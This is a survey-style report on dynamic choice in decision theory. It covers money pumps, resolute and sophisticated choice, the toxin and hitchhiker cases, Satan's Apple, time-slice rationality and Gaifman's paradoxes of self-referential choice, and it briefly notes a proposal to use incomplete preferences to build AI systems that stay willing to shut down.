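For example, when the agent in Raiffa's tree reaches the choice between 1 for certain and a 10/11 chance of 2, the outcome with a 0.89 chance has not occurred. Machina's agent still counts that outcome when it scores its options, using the same risk-weighted formula as before.

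| What the 0.89 chance would have paid | Play safe | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9901 | Play safe |
| Nothing | 0.0121 | 0.02 | Gamble |
| (Agent ignores it) | 1 | 1.65 | Gamble |

The agent faces the same remaining options in the first two rows and chooses differently, so it violates separability. But it does what it would have planned in both trees, and it has no reason to pay anyone to remove an option. It does not need to have made a plan, either. An agent that woke up at the choice point knowing the whole tree would choose the same way, whereas McClennen's agent keeps to a plan because it adopted one. (Updateless agents also take account of branches that did not occur, but they do so by going on using their earlier probabilities.)

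Machina supported his view with the case of a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either outright. The coin favours Abigail, so the mother should obviously give her the treat. But if only the remaining options mattered, the mother would be back where she started, and she should toss again after every toss, without end.

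Gustafsson agrees that the mother should keep to her plan but denies that the case counts against separability. The mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it by favouritism. Her options after the toss, fully described, therefore differ from those she had before it. Hammond's argument needs a limit on such redescription, since otherwise agents could use it to excuse any behaviour. Gustafsson supplies one by proposing that two outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them.

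It also raises a problem for Machina's treatment of the Allais agent. If an agent can reasonably care about a million dollars it might have won without choosing anything, then the outcomes in the two trees differ, and the agent violates neither separability nor Independence. If caring about that is unreasonable, the agent's preferences are mistaken. The dispute then depends on what it is reasonable to care about, which the axioms of expected utility do not settle.

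### The toxin and the hitchhiker

Changing preferences and preferences about risk make it hard to isolate the question of whether a plan can bind. Two well-known cases involve neither.

In 1983 Gregory Kavka imagined a billionaire who offers someone a vial of toxin. Drinking it causes a day of painful illness and no lasting harm. If the person intends at midnight to drink the toxin the following afternoon, the billionaire will pay $1 million in the morning. The person need not drink the toxin to keep the money. Kavka rules out outside incentives and tricks such as hypnosis.

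Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a driver whose car has broken down in the desert. A stranger stops, and the driver promises a reward on reaching home. But the driver cannot lie convincingly, and both know that paying will be worse for the driver than not paying once the driver is home, so the stranger drives away. To put figures on the cases, suppose the day of illness is as bad as losing $10,000, the reward is $1,000, and being left in the desert is as bad as losing $1 million.

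| Case | Someone who would go through with it | Someone who would not | Cost of going through with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin | Gains $990,000 | Gains nothing | $10,000 |
| Hitchhiker | Loses $1,000 | Loses $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Nobody's preferences change in these cases. The difficulty is that the cost comes too late to bring about the benefit. By the afternoon, the million is either in the account or not, and drinking will not affect that. A sophisticated agent sees that it would not drink, so it cannot sincerely intend to, and it gets nothing. (For a clean test, the stranded driver must care only about the money and the danger. Most people would also feel bound by the promise.)

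David Gauthier argues that it is rational to drink and to pay. McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988) summarises Gauthier's thesis in *Morals by Agreement* that, under certain conditions, it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme even where another action would maximise one's utility. Gauthier's later paper "Assure and Threaten" (1994) extends this to deliberation in general. On this view, an agent should judge its whole way of deliberating by its results, and an act is rational if the best way of deliberating calls for it, even if another act would serve the agent better at that moment.

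Thoma describes Gauthier's test for whether an agent should act on an assurance it has given. The agent compares how well it will do if it acts on the assurance with how well it would have done if it had never given it. If acting on the assurance would leave the agent worse off, it is free to do as it likes. Otherwise, it should keep its word. The rescued driver therefore pays, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million, and the person with the vial drinks, since $990,000 is better than nothing. An agent whose threat has failed would usually be free not to carry it out, since carrying it out would leave the agent worse off than if it had never made the threat.

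Parfit accepts that such dispositions are useful but denies that this makes the resulting acts rational. In another of his cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia retells, an armed robber threatens to shoot Moe's children unless Moe opens his safe. Moe expects the robber to kill the whole family afterwards anyway, so that nobody can describe the getaway car. He takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, and he tells the robber to go ahead and kill the children he loves. Threats are now useless, and the robber's best move is to leave before the police come. It was rational for Moe to take the drug, but it hardly follows that it was rational to tell the robber to kill his children.

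Gauthier could reply that the drug stops Moe from deliberating at all, whereas a resolute agent deliberates and acts on the conclusion. That reply deals with Moe's case but not the driver's. The driver, now at home with $1,000 in hand, can agree that it was good to be the sort of person who pays and still ask what they would gain by paying.

Using success to choose between ways of deliberating also raises a problem, which Verbeek takes from the philosopher David Velleman. If choosing a way of deliberating is itself a practical choice, the agent needs some way of deliberating to make it, but does not yet know which way is correct. Velleman concludes that the choice is a matter for theoretical reasoning, where success is the wrong kind of evidence. Verbeek agrees that success is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify a procedure, though he gives it some role. McClennen can still use his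 argument against opponents who appeal to success themselves, including anyone who condemns naive choice for its losses.

Gauthier's reasoning is less convincing for the TV worker. As Thoma points out, the farmers, drivers and toxin drinkers have stable preferences by which to judge a way of deliberating, whereas the TV worker does not. Before the break, the best way of deliberating makes her stop after one episode, but once she has watched it, the best way lets her watch another. Gauthier's test favours the earlier view, and he doesn't explain why. If we defend the earlier view by saying that the urge for a second episode misrepresents what she really wants, then stopping is the best way to get what she wants, and the appeal to ways of deliberating is unnecessary.

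### Gustafsson's objections

Gustafsson asks what happens when a resolute agent reaches a choice she would rather make differently. His main test case is the money pump that begins with an offer to pay a little and keep A. A resolute coffee drinker declines this offer and the later swaps for B and C, so she keeps A for free. But at the last offer she prefers C to A, so a defender of resoluteness has to explain why she refuses it.

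She might refuse C even though she prefers it to A. Gustafsson replies that the descriptions of the outcomes already include everything she cares about, so if she prefers C after taking everything into account, it is irrational to keep A. Without the plan she would have ended up with A−, which is worse than A, and that was a good reason to adopt the plan. But it doesn't justify keeping A at the last offer, because her alternative then is C, which she prefers.

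Perhaps adopting the plan changes her preferences so that she no longer wants C. She would then avoid losing money, but Gustafsson counts this as supporting the money-pump argument, because she escapes only by giving up the cyclic preferences that the argument was meant to discredit. It also alters the problem, since the original tree includes the option of declining the first offer but not that of declining it while changing one's preferences. If we add that option, we can also give it a high enough cost that she would not choose it, and the pump works as before.

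The same reply applies if adopting the plan leaves her unable to deviate. Odysseus could sail past the Sirens tied to the mast or untied, and these were different options. In any case, people can normally break the plans they make.

Another suggestion is that she has a second-order preference for steadfastness, which outweighs her ordinary preferences. Gustafsson answers that whatever she cares about belongs in her overall preferences, which the axioms of expected utility govern. The suggestion then has to be that she values the plan itself. She prefers C to A, but she would rather keep A and stick to her plan than take C and break it. Gustafsson asks why she would care about the plan, since her reasons for adopting it no longer apply at the last offer and merely having adopted it gives her no reason to follow it.

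She might instead care about not being money-pumped. In the standard pump, her last choice is between B and A−, and she could refuse A− because she might once have had A for nothing. But by then she can no longer keep A, so Gustafsson treats it as a sunk cost. In the newer pump, she pays at the first offer, when there is no sunk cost yet. Here Gustafsson reasons backward that if she declines to pay, nobody can pump her afterwards, so her ordinary preferences return and she ends up with B. So even at the start she cannot rationally reach A, and she should disregard it.

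The last, more modest approach is for the agent to follow its plan unless it prefers to deviate. This doesn't help the coffee drinker, who prefers C. It helps only when the agent has no preference either way, and Gustafsson doubts that deviating would be irrational even then.

These objections are strongest against anyone who offers resoluteness as a way to keep cyclic preferences. They are less decisive against McClennen, who claims that the benefits of keeping to plans give the agent a reason to follow through at the later choice. Gustafsson answers that reasons for adopting a plan lapse once the agent has had the benefit, but this is close to separability itself. Gustafsson also acknowledges that ruling out some things an agent might care about departs from a purely formal decision theory.

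### Incomplete preferences and whole plans

The modest approach matters most for agents with incomplete preferences, who for some pairs of options neither prefer one nor find the two equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Kay, who cannot rank a six-day beach holiday with her children against a two-month painting course. She would prefer a seven-day holiday to a six-day one, but she can't rank the longer holiday against the course either. If she had found the six-day holiday and the course equally good, she would have preferred the seven-day holiday to the course.

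Suppose Kay can book seven days now. If she doesn't, she will choose later between six days and the course. She may pass up the seven days, since the course is no worse. Later she may take the six days, since they are no worse than the course. She would then have six days when she could have had seven.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, avoids this with a rule for choosing among whole plans. At each point, the agent takes the plans that its current preferences accept and rules out any that are strictly worse than a plan that was available earlier. Seven days were available at the start and are better than six, so once Kay has let the seven days go, the rule excludes the six and she takes the course. She never has to choose against a preference, because the rule selects only among plans that her current preferences already accept.

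Petersen proves several results about agents whose preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. Under certainty, even a naive agent who follows the rule never ends up with a worse outcome than another available plan would have produced. This also holds under uncertainty if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Sophisticated agents who use a suitable form of backward induction do not need that restriction. Resolute agents avoid such losses by picking an unbeaten plan and carrying it out. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley uses a puzzle about scuba and safari holidays to argue that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still be rational over time.

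Petersen is interested in the rule because of a proposal to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that stay willing to shut down. The proposal would fail if the gaps in those preferences closed over time. A commenter on Petersen's article objects that the rule closes the gaps at the outset, because an agent that has picked its plan then acts as if it had complete preferences. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it was free to go either way and still does not prefer the hay.

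The mule example answers the commenter's objection, but Gustafsson's doubt remains. When Kay chooses between six days and the course, the only reason against taking the six days is that she could once have had seven. If separability holds, that past option cannot make it irrational to take the six. Petersen's rule therefore needs an exception to separability, although a much smaller one than McClennen's.

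### Must an agent follow its preferences between gambles?

Gustafsson's objection to acting against preference treats all of an agent's preferences alike. In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, Thoma argues that preferences between gambles may have a different standing from preferences between outcomes, and that the money-pump case for separability fails either way.

The sophisticated Allais agent takes a sure loss of 0.005 to remove the gamble from Raiffa's tree. To argue from this loss to separability, one has to show that the agent acted irrationally and could rationally have avoided doing so only by changing its preferences.

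First suppose that the agent's attitudes to gambles are among its ends, valued for themselves. If the gambles that matter are those open to it at each moment, it serves its ends throughout. At the start it wants certainty, and given what it would do later, paying is the only way to get it. If the gamble that matters is the one it faced at the outset, it should play safe at the choice point, as Machina recommends, and it never needs to pay. Hammond's premises draw on both views, because consistency is attractive on one and consequentialism on the other. Thoma adds that if such attitudes are ends, even the weakest principles lose their support. An agent that valued certainty enough could reasonably take a sure outcome that was worse than anything the gamble might yield.

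If only outcomes matter and gambles are merely means to them, the payment is a clear mistake, since the agent does worse whatever happens. But on this view the agent doesn't have to gamble at the choice point. Thoma imagines the Cookie Monster, who wants only cookies, deciding whether to give up 40 of them for a coin toss that pays 100 or nothing. Either choice seems a reasonable way to pursue cookies. If rationality allows this much freedom, the Allais agent may play safe at the choice point even though it leans towards gambling. It then keeps its preferences and avoids the loss.

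Defenders of expected utility could resist Thoma's reply by showing that only one attitude to risk serves an agent's desire for outcomes. But that would be an independent argument for their theory, and the money pump was supposed to provide the argument. Thoma's reply does not cover the coffee drinker's cycle or the worker's temptation, because those cases involve certain outcomes and Thoma accepts that choosing against a preference between outcomes seems irrational in itself.

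### What each side gives up

The parties disagree about which of several plausible premises to reject, though they can all agree on how much each kind of agent wins or loses.

| Position | Premise it rejects |
|---|---|
| McClennen and Gauthier | An agent should always do what its present preferences favour among the options it can still reach |
| Machina | Risks that came to nothing have no bearing on the value of what remains |
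| Thoma, if only outcomes matter | An agent must act on whatever preferences it has between gambles |
| Defenders of separability | If one way of choosing reliably leaves agents better off by their own lights, it is the rational one |

The last row is awkward for anyone who also uses money pumps, because they treat the coffee drinker's loss as evidence that she is irrational but have to say that the driver left in the desert has reasoned perfectly well. They can answer that the coffee drinker loses because of how her preferences fit together, while the stranded driver has ordinary preferences and has met someone who rewards a disposition to act against them. (Time-slice views, on which rationality depends only on the agent's state at the moment of choice, would support this answer.) McClennen would reply that the driver's loss also has an internal source, the habit of deciding afresh. Thoma's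 argument cannot settle this disagreement, because the driver at home faces no gamble, only a choice between keeping $1,000 and handing it over.

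## Is a ruinous series of choices irrational if each choice in it is rational?

The agents who have lost out so far in this report had cyclic preferences, changing tastes or an unusual attitude to risk, or they met someone who could read their intentions. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes an agent who ruins herself even though none of this is true of her.

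### Satan's Apple

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he has offered them all within two minutes. Eve may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled from the Garden of Eden. In Meacham's version, the first piece gives her 1/2 a unit of utility, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and expulsion lowers her utility by 10. Eve knows all this. She also believes that whether she takes one piece has no bearing on which others she takes.

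Let x be the total value of the other pieces she takes. Her first choice then looks like this:

| | She takes finitely many others | She takes infinitely many others |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first piece | x + 1/2 | x + 1/2 − 10 |
| Refuse it | x | x − 10 |

Taking the first piece is better by 1/2 in either case. The same reasoning applies to the second piece, with 1/4 in place of 1/2, and to every piece after that, so Eve takes them all. The pieces add up to 1 and expulsion subtracts 10, which leaves her at −9. She would have had 0 if she had refused every piece, and 1023/1024 if she had taken only the first ten.

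Eve maximises expected utility throughout, which in a finite tree would keep her later choices consistent with her best plan. Here, adding any single piece to a plan improves it, but adding all of them ruins it. Taking the first n pieces is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows, while taking every piece is worth −9. There is therefore no best plan for her later choices to follow.

If Eve had to choose all her pieces at once, she could avoid ruin. Arntzenius and colleagues compare her with someone choosing an outfit from a finite wardrobe, whose green trousers go better with everything than any other pair. The best outfit must include the green trousers, since swapping them in would improve any outfit without them. That argument depends on there being a best outfit, but Eve has no best selection of pieces, so she need not take a piece merely because she would do better with it whatever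 else she took. She can choose some large finite number, though she cannot use decision theory to determine exactly which.

A common response to infinite puzzles is to require that utilities have an upper limit. This would resolve another of their cases, taken from Vann McGee. Someone will toss a coin until it lands tails. The first bet pays $3 if tails first comes up on toss 1 and loses $1 if it never comes up. The second loses $4 if tails first comes up on toss 1 and pays $9 if it first comes up on toss 2, and the later bets continue the pattern with growing stakes. Each bet has a positive expected value, but taking them all loses exactly $1 whatever the coin does. This result depends on stakes that grow without limit, whereas Eve's utilities all lie between −10 and 1, so the restriction would not help her.

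### Is the fault an inability to bind oneself?

Arntzenius and colleagues accept the conclusion that Eve is rationally required to take every piece. If she could bind herself at the start to take the first million pieces and no more, she would be choosing everything at once and would be safe. She would also be safe if she were sure that taking the first piece would cause her to take all the rest and that refusing it would cause her to refuse them, because then she should refuse it. This influence would have to be very reliable. If she refused the first piece but had even a one-in-ten-million independent chance of taking each later one, she would still be certain to take infinitely many.

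An ordinary plan to stop after a million pieces won't help her, because she can reconsider when she reaches the next piece, and eating one more will make her better off.

To make this easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with an infinite row of advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece and cares only about Eve's interests. Adviser 37 cannot affect what the others do, so he should recommend taking piece 37. (If he thought the others reasoned as he does, his refusing would be evidence that they would refuse too. An evidential decision theorist would count that in favour of refusing, but Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists and do not.) Together the advisers get Eve expelled, although none of them has made a mistake.

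They conclude that situations like this punish rational agents "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". Eve needs some way to bind herself, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast, even though her values never change.

Meacham extracts a general rule from this defence and calls it the Binding Principle. If a decision theory has a counterintuitive result that arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result does not count against the theory. Unrestricted, the rule would excuse a theory that required people to minimise expected utility whenever they could not bind themselves, so Meacham limits it to theories whose recommendations depend only on the agent's current credences, utilities and options.

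Binding could mean either an extra option that takes the agent straight to the outcome of whatever strategy she picks, or willpower, the capacity to carry out any plan she makes. The defence of Eve requires the extra option. Willpower would not help someone who always follows standard decision theory, because if her plan agrees with the theory, she would have reached the same outcome anyway, and if it does not, she cannot carry it out without departing from the theory.

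Meacham rejects the principle by comparing it with an earlier defence of causal decision theory. Suppose Death has predicted which of two cities a man will visit and is waiting for him there. Deciding on either city gives the man reason to prefer the other, so causal decision theory gives him no stable advice. Some of its defenders reply that the problem goes away if he can perform a mixed act, letting a chance device choose for him. With a coin whose fall Death could not predict, he would have an even chance of survival. But having such a coin changes the problem, and good advice in that case does not excuse bad advice to a man without one. Likewise, Meacham argues that although Eve would be fine with an extra option, that does not improve the theory's advice when she lacks it.

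A weaker and more plausible principle excuses a theory if no theory could have avoided the bad result without binding. Meacham accepts this principle but points out that it does not excuse theories that lead Eve to ruin, because other theories would let her stay in the Garden. One is his "cohesive" decision theory, which tells an agent to follow the strategy that is best by its initial credences and utilities. The agent therefore does what it would have bound itself to do. This theory permits Eve to stop after some large number of pieces, while resolute choice requires her to stop where she planned to.

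The analogy shows that the ruin is a drawback of standard decision theory, but not that the alternatives have smaller drawbacks. A resolute Eve turns down the first piece beyond her plan, even though she believes that taking it would leave her better off whatever else she does. Meacham allows that standard theory might still be the best overall, and acknowledges that cohesive theories also have odd results.

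### Infinite money pumps

Gustafsson thinks that expected-utility maximisers who look ahead are safe from exploitation even in infinite series of offers. In his example, an agent starts with A. An exploiter offers to swap A for A+, which includes a little more money, then A+ for A++, and so on without end. If the agent turns down an offer, the trading stops and it keeps what it has. If it accepts every offer, it must return all the money and pay something extra, which leaves it with A−.

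Suppose that rationality required the agent to accept every offer. At the first offer, the agent would foresee accepting the later ones, so it would expect to end up with A− if it accepted and A if it refused. Accepting would then be irrational, which contradicts the supposition. To show that accepting every offer isn't even permissible, Gustafsson adds a more cautious rule, which forbids an option if some outcome it might rationally lead to is worse than every outcome the alternative might rationally lead to.

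Gustafsson presents this as an answer to Arntzenius and colleagues, because it doesn't assume that agents can bind themselves or influence their later choices. But in his example, refusing an offer ends the series, whereas Satan offers Eve the next piece even after she refuses one.

| If the agent will accept every later offer it gets | Accept the first offer | Refuse the first offer |
|---|---|---|
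| Gustafsson's pump | A− | A |
| Satan's Apple | −9 | −9.5 |

In the pump, an agent who foresees that it would accept every offer has a reason to refuse. But in Satan's Apple, Eve has a reason to accept if she foresees that she would take every piece, because by refusing the first piece she would only miss out on that piece. Supposing that she should take every piece leads to no contradiction, and the cautious rule does not forbid her from taking them all.

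Eve could keep the Garden if she expected to refuse every piece as long as she had taken none, but to take every later piece once she had taken one. Taking the first piece would then cost her the Garden, so she would refuse it. Decision-tree separability makes this expectation hard to justify. Whether or not she takes the first piece, she will face the same later offers and the same penalty, so what is rational for her later should also be the same. If Eve accepts separability and expects to choose rationally, she therefore has little reason to think that her first choice will influence later ones. Without that influence, she will take the pieces and lose the Garden.

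Gustafsson tentatively advises the agent in his example to walk away with A. Any later stopping point would be arbitrary, and an agent that reached it would see no reason to stop there. An agent that takes this advice misses out on money it could certainly have had, but Gustafsson argues that this is different from being exploited, and that we should use money-pump arguments to condemn only exploitation. The distinction does not help Eve, who accepts a series of offers and suffers a loss she could certainly have avoided.

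The natural fallback is to use money-pump arguments only where the series of offers is finite. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that such arguments have no force in infinite cases anyway. The restriction also makes sense because an agent whose preferences form no cycle always has a best plan, or several equally good ones, when there are finitely many outcomes, and Eve has none. But a sure loss then no longer proves by itself that an agent is irrational, because one also has to show that the loss is due to its preferences.

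### The self-torturer and the evaluation of whole series

In Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, a finite series of choices leads to a similarly bad outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never go back down permanently. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one. At setting 1,000 he would have $10 million and excruciating pain, and he would rather be back at 0 without the money.

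The self-torturer's preferences, unlike Eve's, form a cycle, and Gustafsson regards them as irrational for the same reason as the coffee drinker's. Chrisoula Andreou defends them in her book *Choosing Well* (2023). Thoma (2024) explains in *Preferences* that Andreou adds two claims to the usual account of rationality. People judge outcomes as good, poor or terrible as well as ranking them against each other, and standards of rationality apply to series of choices as well as single ones. Barring surprises, the self-torturer should not end up in a worse category than he could have reached. He must therefore stop at some setting, even though he would still prefer the next one.

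Thoma replies that the categories may be unnecessary once rationality covers whole series of choices. She applies to the series the same rule that excluded A− for the coffee drinker, which excludes an option if a rival beats both it and everything it beats. Under this rule, a low setting with a fair amount of money is likely to exclude the torturous settings.

Eve's case gives Andreou a reason to keep the categories. Taking n + 1 pieces beats taking n, and it beats everything that taking n beats, so Thoma's rule excludes every finite number of pieces. The rule also excludes expulsion, so Eve has no permissible option. If we put staying in the Garden in a higher category than expulsion, Andreou's requirement sensibly allows Eve to take any finite number of pieces.

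Neither approach identifies a particular piece that Eve should refuse. After any finite number of pieces she can still meet Andreou's requirement, so taking the next one never breaks it. Arntzenius and colleagues object to norms that apply only to the whole series, because people make decisions one at a time and such a norm would not motivate them in any single decision.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman have suggested how such a norm could guide someone. In their example, a person takes a break from writing an important memo to surf the web. One more second of surfing never prevents the person from finishing the memo, but enough extra seconds will. Tenenbaum and Raffman hold that the person may rationally stop at any moment, even if another second of surfing would be better at that moment, and need only use this permission often enough to finish the memo. Eve could use such a permission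 too, although she would need to use it for every piece after some point. The proposal still rejects the principle that she must always take what is best at the time.

### Is one person over time like several people?

In *Reasons without Persons*, Hedden denies that rationality makes demands on a series of choices as such. On his view, called time-slice rationality, what rationality requires of a person now depends on how they are now. For this purpose, he treats a person's relation to their earlier and later selves as no different in kind from their relation to other people.

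The row of advisers makes the strongest case for this view. Suppose we replace adviser 37 with Eve at the moment of the 37th offer. She wants what he wants, knows what he knows and has no more control than he has over what happens to the other pieces. If he is right to recommend the piece, it is hard to see why she is wrong to take it. Eve as a whole makes no further decision beyond the ones at each piece, so it is also hard to say that the fault lies with her as a whole. The case is stronger if, as Hedden (2012) claims in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, theories of practical rationality evaluate decisions, not the actions that follow from them. Hedden uses this claim to reject money-pump arguments, which start from premises about how a rational agent will behave over time.

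DiGiovanni uses time-slice rationality to argue against dynamic consistency in an online essay that also criticises updateless choice. He treats the agent before and after it learns something as two decision-makers who share values but have different evidence. A sure loss over time then results from both agents' decisions together, and neither agent fully controls it. The earlier agent may bind the later one if it can, or decline an offer because it predicts what the later one will do. But the later agent is not obliged to do something merely because the earlier one intended it, just as people are not obliged to follow a social norm merely because someone else endorses it.

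DiGiovanni's main example is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. Before seeing the boxes, the agent would like to be someone who takes only one. Once it sees the million, it can take the extra $1,000 as well, and from its current perspective, leaving the $1,000 makes nothing better. DiGiovanni argues that the policy of taking one box makes more money only according to probabilities the agent no longer has.

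He makes the same point about the stranded driver who has promised a reward. On the time-slice view, the driver has no reason to pay once safely in the city, even though it seems natural to say that a driver who would have paid for a device to force the payment might as well just pay. DiGiovanni compares the driver to the driver's mother, who values the driver's survival just as much. If she met the two of them in the city and the frail and harmless rescuer demanded that she burn $5, she would have no reason to do it, since her child is already safe.

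DiGiovanni grants that people might benefit from convincing themselves beforehand that updateless choice is rational, but he doubts that this benefit exists in every case where people appeal to it. In some cases, there was no earlier self who would have wanted to bind the later one. In others, people may mistake an intention for a commitment and give something up without getting the benefit.

### Replies to the time-slice view

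DiGiovanni says he sees no independent reason to measure success from any perspective but the agent's own. But the two sides disagree about whether the agent is the person or the momentary stage, so this will not persuade someone who thinks the agent is the person. His argument also relies on the later self knowing more, which is true in the transparent boxes case, but Eve learns only that she has done what she expected to do. All her stages have the same values and relevant evidence, and all would rather she stayed in the Garden, but they have no way to coordinate.

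People can normally coordinate with themselves in some way, unlike advisers in cubicles. Arntzenius and colleagues discuss Fred, who must say "0" or "1" infinitely many times and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time, and he says "0" every time. They say that if Fred could have formed an intention at the start that would have made him more likely to win, he was irrational not to form it. Otherwise, he made no mistake. This places the fault in a particular decision, as a time-slice theorist would want. The verdict on most real people is also harsher than the verdict on Eve, because most people can form intentions that have some effect.

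*Rational choice* gives a different reason to care about the series. It counts a pattern of choice as rational only if, in any finite tree, the pattern leads to an outcome the agent would have accepted in a direct choice from everything available at the start. Suppose a party guest would most like one glass of wine but, having accepted one, always takes a second. The guest can see, without adopting anyone else's values, that these dispositions defeat the guest's own aims. With foresight, the guest would have the host set a limit of one glass. A time-slice theorist can agree that the guest has reason to accept the limit before the party. But the argument gives no reason to stop to the later stage of the guest, who has accepted the first glass and now prefers two to one.

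Other critics argue that some rational requirements must extend over time because the activities they govern do. In *A Reply to the Synchronist*, Podgorski (2016) argues that norms on processes escape Hedden's objections. Reasoning from premises to a conclusion is such a process. It takes time, so no momentary stage of a person does all of it. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) defends the more specific norm that someone with a partial plan should fill in its details. A person who decides to go to Paris but never works out how to get there seems to violate this norm.

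These replies suggest that a strict ban on rational requirements over time is too strong, but they don't show that Eve is irrational. She can reason flawlessly about each piece, and she may have no partial plan to fill in. Gustafsson accepts that some requirements of rationality extend over time. He doubts only that anyone could violate one without also violating a requirement at some moment. If he is right, a critic has to find a piece that Eve should have refused. A defender of resolute choice can point to the first piece beyond the number she planned to take. If she never made a plan, the critic must either fault her for not making one, which assumes that she would have kept to it, or reject Gustafsson's condition.

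## What if choosing an option changes whether it was the right one?

In Satan's Apple, the amount each piece would add to Eve's total doesn't depend on whether she decides to take it. In some other problems, an option looks best only until the agent settles on it. In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, Gaifman (1999) compares these problems with the logical paradoxes about truth and proposes a rule about which reasons an agent may use.

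### The Liar and the Irrational Man

The best-known paradox about truth is the Liar, a sentence such as "This sentence is false." If it is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true. One response is to classify it as neither true nor false. But the paradox returns with the Strengthened Liar, "This sentence is not true." If that sentence is neither true nor false, it is not true, which is what it seemed to mean, so it is true after all.

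Gaifman answers that such a sentence cannot be true or false, because to find out whether it is true, we would first have to find out whether that same sentence is true, and so on without end. The Strengthened Liar argument wrongly assumes that we can check it.

In the corresponding problem about choice, the Irrational Man, Mr. Z. shows Adam two boxes with $10 in each. Adam can take the left box or both. Z. also promises him a $100 bonus if he chooses irrationally, and Adam knows that Z. reasons perfectly and keeps his word. A choice is irrational, in Gaifman's main sense, if the agent believes that another option would bring more.

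Without the bonus, Adam should take both boxes. With it, he might take one box as the irrational choice, expecting a total of $110. But if he expects $110, taking one box is his best option, so it is rational and Z. owes him no bonus. He might then take both boxes as the irrational choice, expecting $120, but that expectation makes taking both rational, so he again earns no bonus. Whichever option he picks to earn the bonus, picking it for that reason forfeits the bonus, and the other option then looks better.

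Adam may conclude that "rational" and "irrational" in Z.'s offer don't apply to his options, which leaves a rationality gap like the gap between truth and falsity. He therefore ignores the offer and takes both boxes. But if taking both is now the only rational choice, taking one would be irrational and would earn him $110, so the original problem returns.

Gaifman therefore removes the bonus condition from Adam's deliberation. Adam still believes that taking one box is worse than taking two, but he may not infer that taking one would earn the bonus, because the condition gives someone trying to choose rationally nothing to aim at. Milder remedies fail because they restart the cycle. For example, if Adam decides that he cannot rank the options and tosses a coin, the toss becomes a third option. Choosing it rationally earns no bonus either, so taking both boxes is better, and the cycle resumes.

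Some people told Gaifman that the game is inconsistent, since Adam wins if and only if he tries not to. He replies that by taking the $20, Adam can still do as well as a rational agent can. The comparison with the Liar is also imperfect, because the condition is meaningful to everyone except Adam while he deliberates. Once Adam has chosen, Z. can check whether the choice was irrational. If Adam took one box on a whim, against his own judgement, he will get the $100, probably to his surprise.

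### A bonus for acting rationally

"This sentence is true" leads to no contradiction, but trying to find out whether it is true is circular in the same way. Its counterpart is the Rational Man, in which Z. offers Adam a $100 bonus for choosing rationally. Adam takes both boxes, expects the bonus and gets it.

The bonus still cannot give Adam an extra reason to take both boxes. Suppose the second box is locked and a locksmith charges $11 to open it. Spending $11 to get $10 is irrational, so Adam would lose the bonus if he hired the locksmith. But if he counted the bonus as part of the reward for opening the box, paying $11 would seem worthwhile. Gaifman concludes that the condition has no place in Adam's deliberation here either. Since this case contains no contradiction, the problem seems to be the circularity.

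### Cassandra's two predictions

In Greek myth, Cassandra foresaw disasters and knew that nobody would heed her warnings. In Gaifman's modern version, Clive asks a friend, also called Eve, to lend him $1,000 and promises to return it with $500 interest. Cassandra, known for predicting people's behavior well, warns Eve that Clive will probably not keep his promise. She also predicts that Eve will lend him the money anyway, and Eve hears of this prediction.

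Eve combines her own probabilities with Cassandra's, weighted by Cassandra's record. Refusing has utility 0.

| Whose probabilities | Repaid with interest (utility 13) | Repaid without interest (7) | Money lost (−16) | Expected utility of lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve's own | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| Cassandra's | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −3.3 |
| Mixed, with weight 0.8 on Cassandra | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.42 | −0.86 |
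| Mixed, with weight 0.7 on Cassandra | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

Eve starts by giving Cassandra a weight of 0.8, so she should refuse to lend. But refusing would falsify Cassandra's second prediction and lower Cassandra's weight to 0.7, where lending looks better. Lending would make the prediction true and raise the weight above 0.8, where refusing looks better again.

A cruder rule produces the same loop. Suppose Eve follows anyone who has been right at least 80% of the time in five or more predictions, and otherwise goes by her feelings, which favour lending. Cassandra has been right seven times out of eight. If Eve refuses, Cassandra's record falls to seven out of nine, or 78%, and she no longer counts as an expert. If Eve lends, the record rises to eight out of nine, and Eve has ignored an expert.

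Gaifman's solution is that Eve cannot use Cassandra's record as a reason for her choice and also count that choice as part of the record. She should leave the second prediction out and refuse. That prediction's failure will matter when she next consults Cassandra. Gaifman adds a harmless-looking counterpart in which a prophet, Jonah, gives advice and predicts that the listener will take it. Taking the advice would confirm Jonah's skill, which seems to be another reason to take it, but Gaifman excludes that reason too.

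### The acyclicity principle

Gaifman represents a choice by a sentence of the form "I make A true, for reasons R". Here A describes something the agent can bring about, and R gives sufficient reasons for choosing it. The principle of acyclicity allows R to refer to any of the available options, but not "in an essential way to the choosing from these options", except through signalling. A reference is essential if the agent cannot restate the reasons without it.

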